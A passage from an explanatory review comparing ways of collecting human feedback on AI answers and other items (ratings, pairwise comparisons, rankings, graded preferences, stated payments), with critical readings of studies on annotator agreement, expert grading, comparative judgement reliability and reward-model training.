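| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

Training on comparisons looks about twice as good as training on ratings when the test uses comparisons, but the two are practically tied when the test uses ratings. A developer who trains and tests in the same format could therefore overestimate how much the choice of training format matters.

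With 553 instructions, however, chance could produce much of this pattern. If the four win rates are independent, the change in the gap between the two reward models is about one and a half standard errors. The pattern is more credible because it also appeared when GPT-3.5 did the judging and when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons before training.

### The same people in both formats

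Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided one weakness of the earlier study by having the same people use both formats. They took 720 items from a public Anthropic dataset, half from its helpfulness part and half from its harmlessness part. Each item was a conversation with two possible replies. The annotators, 33 people on a graduate computer science course, rated each reply from 1 to 5. At a different time, with the items reshuffled, they made graded comparisons of the same replies, choosing "no preference", "a little better" or "much better".

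Two annotators judged every item. To make the formats comparable, the researchers converted each annotator's two ratings into a preference or a tie.

| Agreement on which reply is better | Two people, both rating | Two people, both comparing | One person, both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 54% | 59% | 60% |
| Same verdict, or at least one tie | 86% | 81% | 88% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

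People agreed about equally well in both formats. When comparing, they gave identical verdicts more often but also opposite verdicts more often, because they declared fewer ties. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence for the common belief that comparisons are more reliable. Weighted kappa on the full scales, which also accounts for how strongly people disagreed, was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the graded comparisons.

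The last column suggests that changing the format altered the verdicts less than changing the person did. A person's ratings and comparisons pointed to opposite replies only 12% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev emphasise that the match is far from perfect, and argue that the two formats may measure related but different things. They note that agreement between people is higher than agreement between formats once the items on which two people disagree most are removed. But removing those items is bound to raise agreement between people, so the comparison is weak evidence about the formats.

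Isolating the effect of the format would have required some annotators to do the same task twice in the same format. If a person who repeats the comparisons gives the same verdict only 60% of the time, the format has no visible effect, but if the figure is 90%, the effect is large. Neither this study nor that of Bansal and colleagues measured this intra-rater agreement, so the effect of the format remains unknown.

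Another result in the study suggests that much of the disagreement was unstable. Annotators differed by three or more steps on about 10% of ratings and 13% of graded comparisons, but mostly on different items. The overlap was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, where chance alone would give at least 0.1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that an item's difficulty depends more on the format than on the item itself. Passing errors would also explain the low overlap, because the same people judged each item in both formats, and lasting differences of opinion should have made them disagree both times.

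Adding the converted ratings to the comparisons as extra judgements didn't raise agreement much either. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows more than two judgements per item, went from 0.44 to 0.45. When the researchers gave the items to language models, the models tended to agree with each other more than the human annotators did, which may partly reflect shared biases. The models agreed moderately with people about which reply was better, but poorly about how much better.

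These studies of AI answers had no correct answers to check against, so they measured reliability but not validity. The experiments with circles and piano notes show that comparing can reduce actual errors, but people can see or hear which of two is larger or higher, whereas a crowd worker can't tell which of two medical answers is true just by seeing them side by side.

### Best-worst scaling and three other methods

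In best-worst scaling, the evaluator sees a small set of items, often four, and picks the best and the worst. With four items, these two choices settle the order of five of the six pairs, and the evaluator doesn't have to rank the middle two. The choices convey up to 3.6 bits, compared with 4.6 for a full ranking.

In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025) tried the method alongside three others at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany. They used eight texts, two from each of four language models, all answering a question about listening tests from a page on the institute's intranet. Twenty participants, five per method, judged the texts for honesty and comprehensibility.

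| Method | Mean time | People recommended | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating each text on a scale | 26 min | 13 | €69 |
| Yes-or-no questions about each text | 33 min | 160 | €1,044 |
| Best-worst scaling, four texts at a time | 38 min | 153 | €1,170 |
| Pairwise comparison of all pairs | 61 min | 187 | €2,297 |

The last two columns give estimates of the resources needed to detect differences among the eight texts with enough statistical power. Comparisons appear to need more than 30 times as much as ratings, but most of that difference comes from the recommended number of people, which depends on effect sizes. Effect size estimates from such small groups are very unreliable, so the ratio could easily be much smaller.

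The times are more informative, although they depend heavily on the design. Participants in the comparison group judged all 28 possible pairs on 10 criteria, making 280 comparisons, while those in the rating group gave 80 ratings. On average, a comparison took about 13 seconds and a rating about 20. Comparing took longer overall because there were so many pairs. Comparing each text with one common reference would have required only seven. Three of the five found judging the full set tedious or exhausting, and some participants skimmed the texts, which could make later comparisons less accurate than earlier ones.

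All four methods put GPT-4 first overall and Mistral-7B last. Luminous Base ranked ahead of Llama 2 in pairwise comparisons and behind it in the other three methods. For individual texts, most of the methods gave strongly correlated rankings, with a tau above 0.5, but on comprehensibility the results of best-worst scaling didn't correlate strongly with any other method's. Each group had five people, so this could reflect who happened to be in the group as much as the method.

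Popp and colleagues also compared the rankings with an automatic score of each text's similarity to a reference answer. All four methods correlated strongly with this score overall, ratings and best-worst scaling slightly more than the others. But the researchers had used the same score to choose the worst text from each model, so any method that could separate these texts from the good ones was likely to do well. This makes the comparison a weak test of which method is most accurate.

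### Rankings of more than two items

None of these experiments asked anyone for a full ranking. Bansal and colleagues call their comparisons "rankings", but each involved only two answers. Best-worst scaling used sets of four.

Counting dots is a convenient way to test rankings because the true order is known. PrefLib's *Mechanical Turk Dots (00024)* contains rankings of four images by about 800 crowd workers at each of four levels of difficulty. In the hardest version the images have 200, 203, 206 and 209 dots, and in the easiest 200, 209, 218 and 227. In *Enhancing Collective Estimates by Aggregating Cardinal and Ordinal Inputs*, Kemmer, Yoo and colleagues had people both rank dot images and estimate the number of dots, so the two formats can be compared directly against the true counts.

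Ranking four images is still much easier than ranking nine long answers. In the earlier example, a ranking of nine loses its advantage per answer read if accuracy on a pair falls from 67% to about 60%. None of these experiments measured whether accuracy falls that far. To find out, researchers could have people judge the same answers in pairs and in lists of nine, using questions with known correct answers. Some people would also need to repeat each task in the same format, to separate the effect of the longer list from ordinary inconsistency.

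## Studies of experts who rank, compare and grade

When crowd workers and students judged AI answers, they agreed with each other about as much when rating as when comparing. Specialists might be different, because many of them use a grading scale at work and have been taught what separates one grade from the next. Researchers have studied this with eye doctors, translators, peer reviewers, cancer specialists and examiners.

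### Eye doctors

In retinopathy of prematurity, blood vessels grow abnormally in the retinas of babies born early. Doctors grade photographs of the retina as normal, pre-plus or plus, depending on how swollen and twisted the vessels look. A grade of plus is an important sign that the baby needs treatment.

Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, had six experts, each with at least ten years' experience of the disease, grade 34 images and also compare them in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's comparisons into an order of severity with the Elo method, which comes from chess and raises an item's score whenever it wins a comparison. Agreement on the grades was poor, with a mean weighted kappa of 0.27, ranging from 0.06 to 0.63. The correlation between two experts' orders of severity averaged 0.84 and was never below 0.74.

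These figures make comparisons look about three times as reliable, but kappa and correlation measure different things. Suppose two doctors rank 34 images in the same order of severity. The first grades the worst 10 images as plus, the next 10 as pre-plus and the other 14 as normal. The second is quicker to see disease and grades 20 as plus, 10 as pre-plus and 4 as normal. The correlation between their orders is 1, but they give the same grade to only 14 images, and weighted kappa is 0.39 if a two-step disagreement counts double. An order built from comparisons also pools several judgements of each image, which cancels some of the random error, whereas each grade is a single judgement.

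The experts do seem to differ in this way. In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, a companion paper with the same main title, Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues arranged the images by average grade and looked at where each of eight experts switched from one grade to the next. Each expert had personal cut points and was consistently stricter or more lenient than the others. A statistical model that used only the image and the expert's identity explained 82% of the variation in grades in one set of images and 66% in another. The remaining third in the second set is random error or real disagreement about which eyes look worse, so cut points are a large part of the problem but not all of it.

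The 34 images also seem to have been unusually difficult. Individual experts matched a reference diagnosis on 29% to 79% of them, compared with 80% to 94% of a separate set of 100 images. These experts therefore probably disagree less about ordinary cases than a kappa of 0.27 suggests.

When Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues ranked the images by average grade, the order had a correlation of 0.92 with the ranking from comparisons. Moleta, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in a third paper titled *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, used only grades. One group of experts graded 34 images in 2007, and a second group graded the same images in 2016. Mean kappa was 0.36 in the first group and 0.22 in the second, but the two orders of severity, calculated from average grades, had a correlation of 0.94. A developer who already has grades from several experts for each answer may therefore learn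 little more about the order by also asking for comparisons.

The second group gave a higher average grade to 30 of the 34 images, which Moleta and colleagues take as evidence that experts had come to diagnose the disease at an earlier stage. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that grades collected years apart need caution when combined. Such a shift would not have affected pairwise comparisons.

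Experts who only compare cases avoid disagreeing about where the boundary lies, because they don't have to place it. But a doctor has to decide whether to treat a particular baby, and knowing that this baby's eyes look worse than another's doesn't settle that. Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues suggest a continuous severity score, and *SmartPlus* describes software that calculates one from the shape of the vessels. Somebody still has to choose the score at which treatment begins, just as somebody has to grade the anchors that turn comparisons of AI answers into grades.

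A misplaced boundary between grades can greatly distort the results. In a small study, *Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Comparative Assessment* (Al-Roubaie, 2026), one junior clinician graded 90 images for a different eye disease and also judged 3,000 pairs of them, doing both tasks twice. In both rounds of grading, the clinician found disease in all 90 images, including the 10 healthy ones. Rankings from the comparisons gave the correct result for 8 of the 10 healthy images in the first round and all 10 in the second.

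Al-Roubaie concludes that comparing was more accurate and more repeatable than grading. The results for whether disease was present don't support the claim about repeatability, since the grader made the same ten mistakes twice, while the comparison results changed for two images. The claim about accuracy is also uncertain, because getting a diagnosis from a ranking requires a cut-off for where disease begins, and the paper doesn't explain how it was chosen. If the cut-off used the known number of healthy images, the comparison method had information that the grader lacked. The pairs also never contained two images of the same grade, which made them easier than pairs drawn at random.

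### Professional translators

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) provides a fairer test because it used the same statistic for every format. Eight professional translators judged news machine-translated from Chinese to English, and ten judged news machine-translated from English to German. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats.

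In the first format, the translator sees one translation at a time, highlights each error, and labels its type and severity (major or minor). A formula then turns the errors into a score. The second format is the same except that two translations appear side by side. In the third, the translator compares two translations on a five-step scale that allows ties, without marking errors. The researchers reduced all the results to a win, a loss or a tie for each pair before measuring agreement.

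| | Errors marked, one at a time | Errors marked, side by side | Graded comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (alpha), Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (alpha), English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per translation | – | About 20% more | About 60% less |

Agreement is low throughout, partly because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality. The graded comparison produces barely more agreement than marking errors one translation at a time. Side-by-side error marking produces more, especially for German, but Song and colleagues say that neither side-by-side format significantly increased agreement among these experts. The Chinese–English figures exclude every passage judged by one translator whose results differed greatly from the others', which reduced the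 sample from 377 to 220.

Seeing both translations had a clearer effect on how consistently people marked errors. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, translators working on one at a time highlighted it the same way in both only 27% of the time, compared with 68% when they saw the two side by side. Penalising an error in one translation but missing it in the other creates a score difference unrelated to quality, which probably explains why there were so few ties when translations were scored one at a time.

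Direct comparison can't explain all of that improvement, because consistency also rose from 27% to 47% for translations that had never appeared side by side. Song and colleagues suggest that making comparisons sharpened the translators' standards. But the translators marked errors one translation at a time in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024, with other projects in between, so the extra year of practice could have had the same effect.

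The graded comparison was by far the cheapest format per translation. Song and colleagues' preprint put the cost saving at about a third, less than the time saving reported in the final version. They warn that subtle differences in quality are hard to detect with this format, and their main evidence is a pair of English–German systems. One system was significantly better under both error-marking formats, but the graded comparison slightly favoured the other, and 37% of its judgements were ties.

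All three formats put the two systems in the same order in nine of the ten pairs, but the graded comparison found a statistically significant difference in eight pairs, and each error-marking format did so in six pairs. For two Chinese–English pairs, one-at-a-time marking gave no clear winner, while the graded comparison gave a very clear one. Nobody knows the true quality of the systems, so it's impossible to tell which format was right. The translators may have noticed a real difference that the error formula didn't capture, or preferred the smoother of two texts with the same number of errors.

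The graded comparison does not record what was wrong. When translators marked the Chinese–English translations side by side, they found 3,027 major accuracy errors, compared with 2,120 when they saw one text at a time, even though they marked fewer errors overall. They had previously labelled some of the additional errors as style or terminology, but a check of 50 passages found many that they had missed altogether. The number hardly increased for German. A developer who collects only preferences would learn that one translation was better, but not that the other had changed the meaning of the source.

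### Peer reviewers

Nihar Shah, who led the experiments with circles and piano notes, later studied a much larger group of experts. In *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017) analysed reviews of 2,425 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 5 for technical quality, originality, potential impact and clarity. Once the reviews were in, the organisers asked the reviewers to rank all the papers they had read, and 2,189 reviewers did so. The average reviewer had about four papers.

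On each of the four criteria, a reviewer gave two papers the same score more than 30% of the time, and ties were even more common among the better papers. A ranking has no ties, but two reviewers who ranked the same two papers disagreed about their order roughly as often as reviewers did when scoring.

Ranking may still have added information. Reviewers had to order pairs that their scores left tied, presumably the hardest ones. If they had guessed on those pairs, the rankings should have contained more disagreement than the scores. This argument works only if the figure for scores leaves out tied pairs, as another analysis in the paper does.

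That other analysis looked for a group of papers on which reviewers agreed no better than chance. Among the top 30% of papers by average score, when two reviewers each had a preference between two papers, they preferred the same one no more than 51% of the time. This is partly a result of how the papers were chosen. If two papers have similar averages, a reviewer who strongly prefers the first has usually been offset by another who prefers the second. Still, the result suggests that experts find it hard to rank good papers, and a format that forces them to do so won't necessarily produce a ranking that others would share.

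Individual NIPS reviewers were fairly consistent between scoring and ranking. The median of a reviewer's four scores for each paper agreed with that reviewer's ranking in about 90% of pairs. The figure was 60% for the students who rated and compared AI replies, but they did the two tasks at different times, and the 60% counts ties as mismatches. The NIPS reviewers had already scored the papers when they ranked them and may have wanted their rankings to match their scores.

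Collecting both scores and rankings lets an organiser ask reviewers about the exceptions. In 55 cases, a reviewer gave one paper a higher score than another on all four criteria and then ranked it lower. In 349 cases, a reviewer ranked a paper with a "fatal flaw" above one without. Some of these reviewers may have had good reasons, but others had probably made a mistake. Shah and colleagues recommend asking for scores on separate criteria together with one overall ranking.

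### Cancer specialists judging AI answers

In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026), seven breast cancer physicians from German university hospitals read AI-written treatment plans for 20 fictitious patients. ChatGPT-5 Thinking and two products made for medical use, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, had each written a plan for every patient. The physicians didn't know which system had written which plan. They rated every plan from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including safety and completeness, and then ranked the three plans for each patient.

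The physicians agreed moderately on the ratings, with an alpha between 0.46 for safety and 0.60 for the quality of the therapy. For the rankings, the researchers used Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking and close to 0 when a large group doesn't agree at all. W averaged 0.77, which for seven judges corresponds to an average correlation of 0.73 between two physicians' rankings.

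As with the eye doctors, the rankings look more reliable, but nearly all the agreement comes from ChatGPT placing first in 135 of the 140 rankings. If seven physicians always ranked ChatGPT first and ordered the other two at random, W would average 0.79. If ChatGPT also missed first place at random, as rarely as it did in the study, W would average about 0.74. The reported W is between these figures, so it is good evidence that the physicians agreed on the best plan but almost no evidence that they agreed on the order of the other two.

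The physicians may also have shared a preference for ChatGPT's plans because they were longer. They averaged 927 words, compared with 322 for OpenEvidence's and 419 for Prof. Valmed's. A longer plan can be more complete, but people also tend to favour length for its own sake, and the study had no patient outcomes to show which plan was right.

The ratings showed whether physicians considered the plans safe, which the rankings did not. On safety, ChatGPT's plans averaged 4.4, OpenEvidence's 2.9 and Prof. Valmed's 2.6, where 3 meant that the physician neither agreed nor disagreed that the plan was safe. Even the second-ranked tool therefore averaged below neutral on safety.

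### Examiners and the reliability of pooled comparisons

Schools and exam boards have used pairwise comparisons on a larger scale. In comparative judgement, examiners see two pieces of work, called scripts, and choose the better one. An analyst then fits the Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices and uses the latent scores in place of marks. Published reliability figures for this method are often above 0.9, which seems far better than those in the studies of translators or physicians.

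The usual figure is the scale separation reliability:

SSR = (variance of the estimated scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated scores

Scale separation reliability (SSR) estimates the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between scripts. If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 0.4, SSR is 0.9. Split-half reliability is easier to interpret. The analyst divides the judges into two groups at random, calculates a separate set of scores from each group's choices, and finds the correlation between the two sets. Repeating this with many random splits gives a typical value.

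Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, obtained the original data from 101 judging sessions, about three quarters of them in education, and calculated both measures. The median SSR was 0.91 and the median split-half reliability was 0.79. Much of the difference arises because each half has only half of the data. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliability grows when k times as many judgements are pooled:

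new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.79 and k at 2, the result is 0.88, close to the median SSR.

The same formula shows why these figures can't be compared directly with the agreement between two translators. Kinnear and colleagues recommend that each script appear in at least 20 comparisons, which usually produces an SSR of 0.8 or more. If 20 comparisons give a reliability of 0.8, a score based on a single comparison would have a reliability of only about 0.17. The high figures are for scores averaged over many judgements, while AI preference datasets typically contain only one judgement of each pair. The formula is only approximate for comparisons, but the gap between 0.8 and 0.17 is too large for that to matter.

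Earlier recommendations for the number of comparisons per script vary. Verhavert and others' 2019 meta-analysis of 49 sessions, as summarised by Kinnear and colleagues, found that each script needs 10 to 14 comparisons for an SSR of 0.7 and 26 to 37 for 0.9. A simulation study recommended at least 41 per script to make the SSR accurate. Each comparison involves two scripts, so comparing 100 scripts 20 times each takes 1,000 comparisons.

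Whether comparing scripts is efficient depends on how long each comparison takes. If one examiner's marks have a reliability of 0.6, averaging the marks of three examiners would raise it to 0.82, about the same reliability as comparing each script 20 times. For 100 scripts, that means 300 marks or 1,000 comparisons, so comparing saves time only if judging a pair takes less than 30% of the time needed to mark one script. This may be realistic for short essays that examiners can judge at a glance, but it seems less likely for long medical answers with facts to check.

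More comparisons don't raise the SSR much if the judges want different things. Three of the sessions that Kinnear and colleagues analysed had an SSR below 0.8 even though each item appeared in over 100 comparisons. In all three, members of the public were comparing food (coffee, ice cream and pizza). A high SSR also doesn't guarantee that another group of judges would agree. One session with nine novice judges had an SSR of 0.76 but a split-half reliability of 0.26. Kinnear and colleagues therefore suggest treating 0.8, rather than the customary 0.7, as the minimum acceptable SSR.

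### Adaptive pairing

Some of the highest figures come from adaptive comparative judgement, in which software uses the results so far to choose each new pair. The software pairs scripts whose current scores are close, because a comparison with a predictable result adds little information. Supporters say this achieves a given reliability with fewer comparisons.

In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce high scale separation reliability (SSR), above 0.8, even when the results of the comparisons are random.

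This can happen even when all the essays are equally good and the judges choose by tossing a coin. Some essays win their first few comparisons by luck, and the software then matches them with each other. From then on each wins about half the time, which fits the model's prediction for essays with equal scores, whether those scores are high or low. The early losers are likewise matched among themselves. Only the early comparisons, decided by luck, link the two groups, so the gap between their scores persists. Meanwhile, further comparisons within each group reduce the standard errors. With a large variance in scores and small errors, the SSR formula gives a high reliability.

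The same problem appeared with real examiners. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes how separate groups of examiners judged the same 150 school essays, one group with adaptive pairs and the other with random pairs. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports an SSR of 0.97 for the adaptive group. When examiners compared every possible pair from a smaller set of essays, the SSR fell to 0.82.

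Random pairing gave a lower estimated reliability, 0.70, but its scores correlated slightly more strongly with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one by the same student. On this evidence, adaptive pairing made the scores look much more reliable without making them more valid.

Across many studies, Kinnear and colleagues found a mean SSR of 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without, among sessions in which each script appeared in fewer than 52 comparisons. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) adds that the bias from adaptive pairing may change the order of the scripts as well as the reported reliability. According to the same paper, the company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive in response to these concerns, and No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. The developers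 of the original software also devised a correction, and *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* recounts its history.

A developer who chooses pairs of AI answers by their current scores faces the same risk. Adding some randomly chosen pairs throughout would help, because answers that lost early would then have a chance to beat answers that won early. If the scores predict the results of the random pairs much less well than the scores' standard errors imply, the scores are too spread out.

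### Longer lists

Most of these experts judged two or three items at a time. Only the conference reviewers regularly ranked more, and their lists averaged about four papers. The lists varied in length, but Shah and colleagues report agreement for all the lists together, so their results don't show whether agreement was lower for longer lists.

The annual WMT machine translation contests first asked people to score fluency and accuracy on five-point scales. According to Song and colleagues, the organisers switched in 2007 to asking people to rank five translations at once, to improve agreement both between judges and when the same judge repeated a task. A ranking of five implies ten pairwise comparisons, and the organisers later split the rankings into these pairs.

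The translation contests had moved from ratings to rankings, but in 2016 they returned to ratings, using a scale from 0 to 100. These ratings were reliable if each item had at least 15 judgements. As systems improved, the ratings began to place good human translations below machine output, and in 2021 the contests began having experts mark errors. We can't use these changes to measure the effect of list length alone, because the translations, the judges and the questions changed along with the format.

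Researchers have reasons to suspect that longer lists are harder to rank. Song and colleagues used pairs in their study because they expected more translations to increase mental effort and possibly reduce agreement, and they call for separate research on the question. They also found that translators agreed most on the shortest passages when judging translations side by side, so the amount of text may matter as well as the number of items. Shah and colleagues cite a 1997 study in which people's rankings of 18 values by importance were unstable, and a 2009 paper arguing that ranking more than a handful of statements demands too much of people. Neither gives a limit for experts, because ranking values or statements is quite different from ranking answers that can be right or wrong.

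The effect is hard to measure because agreement changes with the length of the list even if people judge just as carefully. Suppose evaluators follow the Plackett–Luce model and neighbouring answers are 1 unit apart, so that the better of two neighbours ranks higher 73% of the time. The table shows how well an evaluator's ranking would match the true order.

| List | Pairs in the wrong order | Expected tau with the true order |
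|---|---|---|
| 2 answers, 1 unit apart | 27% | 0.46 |
| 4 answers, 1 unit apart | 18% | 0.64 |
| 9 answers, 1 unit apart | 9% | 0.81 |
| 9 answers, spread over the same range as the 4 | 25% | 0.51 |

Tau rises from 0.46 to 0.81 if the extra answers widen the range of quality, because a long list then contains many easy pairs. It falls from 0.64 to 0.51 if nine answers span the same range of quality as four. The evaluator is equally careful in every row, so a lower tau for lists of nine than for lists of four wouldn't show that people had become tired or confused. A sound test would measure how often people put the same pairs of answers in the right order as the list gets longer.

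Similarly, even an evaluator whose attention never lapses should make more errors in the middle of a list than at the top, because the middle answer has close neighbours on both sides and the best answer has them on only one. With nine answers 1 unit apart, such an evaluator puts the fifth-best answer in the wrong order with 0.91 others on average, and the best with 0.46. Only a difference larger than this twofold one would suggest that people neglect the middle of the list. With four answers the contrast is smaller, at 0.66 for the second-best and 0.44 for the best.

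The time a ranking takes depends mostly on how much the evaluator can remember. The three treatment plans for each breast cancer patient totaled about 1,670 words, so nine plans of the same average length would total about 5,000. By the earlier calculation, an evaluator would have to read about 25 answers in separate pairs to match one ranking of nine. Someone who reads each of the nine once and remembers them well enough to rank them does nearly two thirds less reading. But sorting nine answers can take 19 decisions, and an evaluator who reread both answers for each decision would read 38. Ranking saves reading only if the evaluator rereads each answer fewer than two times on average, which is plausible for short answers but doubtful for treatment plans of several hundred words.

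## Training experiments with richer feedback

Developers collect richer feedback to train better systems, so a format matters mainly for the reward model or assistant it produces. Experiments that compare formats are hard to interpret because a new format usually needs a new training loss. If a system trained on ratings with one loss beats a system trained on comparisons with another, either the ratings or the loss could be the reason. Many experiments also use simulated labels, which a program calculates from a known reward. These experiments show how much a format could help if people used it as the program does, but they don't test whether people can use it that way.

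### Rankings in simulated driving and landing

An early test of rankings used a driving simulator and a game about landing a spacecraft. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from the centre of the lane. Their algorithm estimated the weights from 25 questions, each showing three or five trajectories. A simulated evaluator with known weights either ranked all of them or picked the best one. Rankings brought the estimated weights closer to the true ones than picking the best did, and ranking three trajectories worked as well as picking the best of five.

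The experiment's baseline was a choice of the best from several, not a pairwise comparison, so it doesn't measure how many comparisons a ranking is worth. The Plackett–Luce model also predicts that rankings will do well here because, if the trajectories are nearly equal, a ranking of three is worth 2.3 independent comparisons and a choice of the best of five is worth 1.6.

Fifteen people also trained a real robot arm for the study, but they chose between trajectories rather than ranking them. Several complained about the wait for each question, which took the computer about 45 seconds to generate. When questions take this long, ranking is attractive even if it takes people longer, because each question yields more information. There still seems to be no direct test in which people both rank AI answers and compare the same answers in separate pairs.

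### Stated payments as a measure of strength

Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that ordinary comparisons can't settle trade-offs between prompts, also collected data on strength of preference. Their CardinalPrefs dataset contains more than 25,000 judgements from five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience of labelling AI answers. The labellers chose the better of two answers and stated the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. For part of the dataset, they instead stated each improvement's size relative to a reference improvement. They said this took about 6% to 10% longer than a plain choice.

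To train on these amounts, Whitfill and Slocum modified direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO calculates an answer's reward from how much more likely the assistant has become to give it since training began. If d is the reward of the better answer minus that of the worse one, and w is the stated payment, the two losses for a pair are

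DPO: −ln [1 / (1 + e^−d)]

payments: (d − w)²

DPO pushes every gap upwards, whereas the payment loss aims for a gap that matches the stated value.

One experiment used human labels but trained no language model. Labellers judged two systems that differed on only three prompts, and each method then chose which system to favour. In this setting, DPO in effect favours the system that wins more prompts, and the payment method favours the one with the larger total payment. A choice counted as correct if it matched the labeller's overall preference or if the labeller had none. The payment method was correct in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. The figures imply that the labeller had no overall preference in 12 of these. In the other 36, the payment method was right 32 times.

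This is good evidence that the amounts contain information about trade-offs. The new loss can't explain the result, because with equal payments it would favour the same system as DPO. But if the same people gave the payments and the overall verdicts, they may have tried to make the two consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded one that had given promising results, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

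Whitfill and Slocum next trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on simulated labels. A reward model scored pairs of answers, and the payment method received the exact difference between the scores, while DPO received only which score was higher. The payment method produced answers with a 50% higher average reward, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. They conclude that it would still outperform DPO with a tenth of the data, but the step counts support a seventh, not a tenth.

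The simulation favours the payment method in two ways. Its payment labels were exact measurements on the same scale the researchers used to score the results, while real payments are noisy. The simulated choices were also free of error, and noisy choices would have given DPO some information about the strength of preferences.

The most realistic experiment trained the same language model on the human judgements in CardinalPrefs.

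| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Agreement on pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreement on pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

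The payment-trained model did better on important pairs and worse on style, as expected if payments direct training towards the differences that matter. But both style figures are multiples of one ninth, so they may be based on as few as nine pairs. Guessing would give about 50% agreement, so neither model had learned much about the labellers' preferences. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions on which an AI judge compares answers, the win rates correspond to about 19 and 30 wins, a difference of one and a half standard errors if the results are independent.

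The results also depended heavily on a setting that controls how closely the assistant must stay to its starting point. At one value, the payment-trained model agreed with people on 65% of new pairs and the choice-trained model on 50%. At another, both agreed on only 34%, which is worse than guessing. The payment-trained model did at least as well as the choice-trained model at every value tested, but changing the setting shifted the results by much more than most of the differences in the table.

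It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the payments. A training run that used the squared-error loss with equal payments would have isolated the effect of the loss, but the paper doesn't include one. On standard tests of knowledge and truthfulness, the two models scored almost the same.

The labellers' payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research showing that hypothetical payments are usually close to real ones, but that research concerns goods people might buy. Labellers may find it harder to say what a better answer to a stranger's question is worth. Only one labeller judged each pair in the training data, and on a small shared set the labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

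Some high payments may also reflect faulty data. In the paper's randomly chosen example of a high payment, the rejected answer is "#NAME?", an error that spreadsheets show when they misread text as a formula. If such errors are common among the high payments, they could affect the results considerably, because a squared-error loss is sensitive to large values.

### Finer grades and ties from a simulated crowd

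Liu and colleagues kept the loss the same and changed only how detailed the labels were. They simulated all the labels. A large reward model estimated what share of people would prefer the first answer in each pair, and a program turned this share into a plain vote, a three-level label or a five-level label. They then trained two small reward models on each kind of label, and on the exact shares, and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs with a known better answer.

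| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain votes | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact shares | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a "same" option. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, all the models were 93% to 94% accurate, so finer labels mainly helped with unfamiliar material.

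The loss didn't change, so these gains come from the information in the labels, but the program supplied information that people may not have. If 80% of people prefer an answer, the program labels the pair "same" 40% of the time and "better" 60% of the time, so each label carries as much information as nearly three plain votes. Human evaluators don't know the population's preferences and have no reason to divide their answers in these proportions. The experiment therefore supports Liu and colleagues' theorem about unbiased labels, but it doesn't show that people's labels are unbiased.

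A second set of runs tested ties by replacing some of 32,768 comparisons that had a winner with pairs labelled "same". With a quarter of the pairs tied, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma and hardly changed for Llama. With half the pairs tied, accuracy was slightly lower for both models than with no ties.

Ties had a much clearer effect on confidence. When a quarter of the pairs were tied, an error measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes fell from 6.5 to 0.6 for Gemma and from 1.0 to 0.3 for Llama. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the gaps between scores, so this effect could matter even when accuracy doesn't change. Developers who discard ties also lose labels they have already paid for. The experiment didn't capture this loss because it kept the number of pairs fixed.

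### Human ratings and comparisons of the same answers

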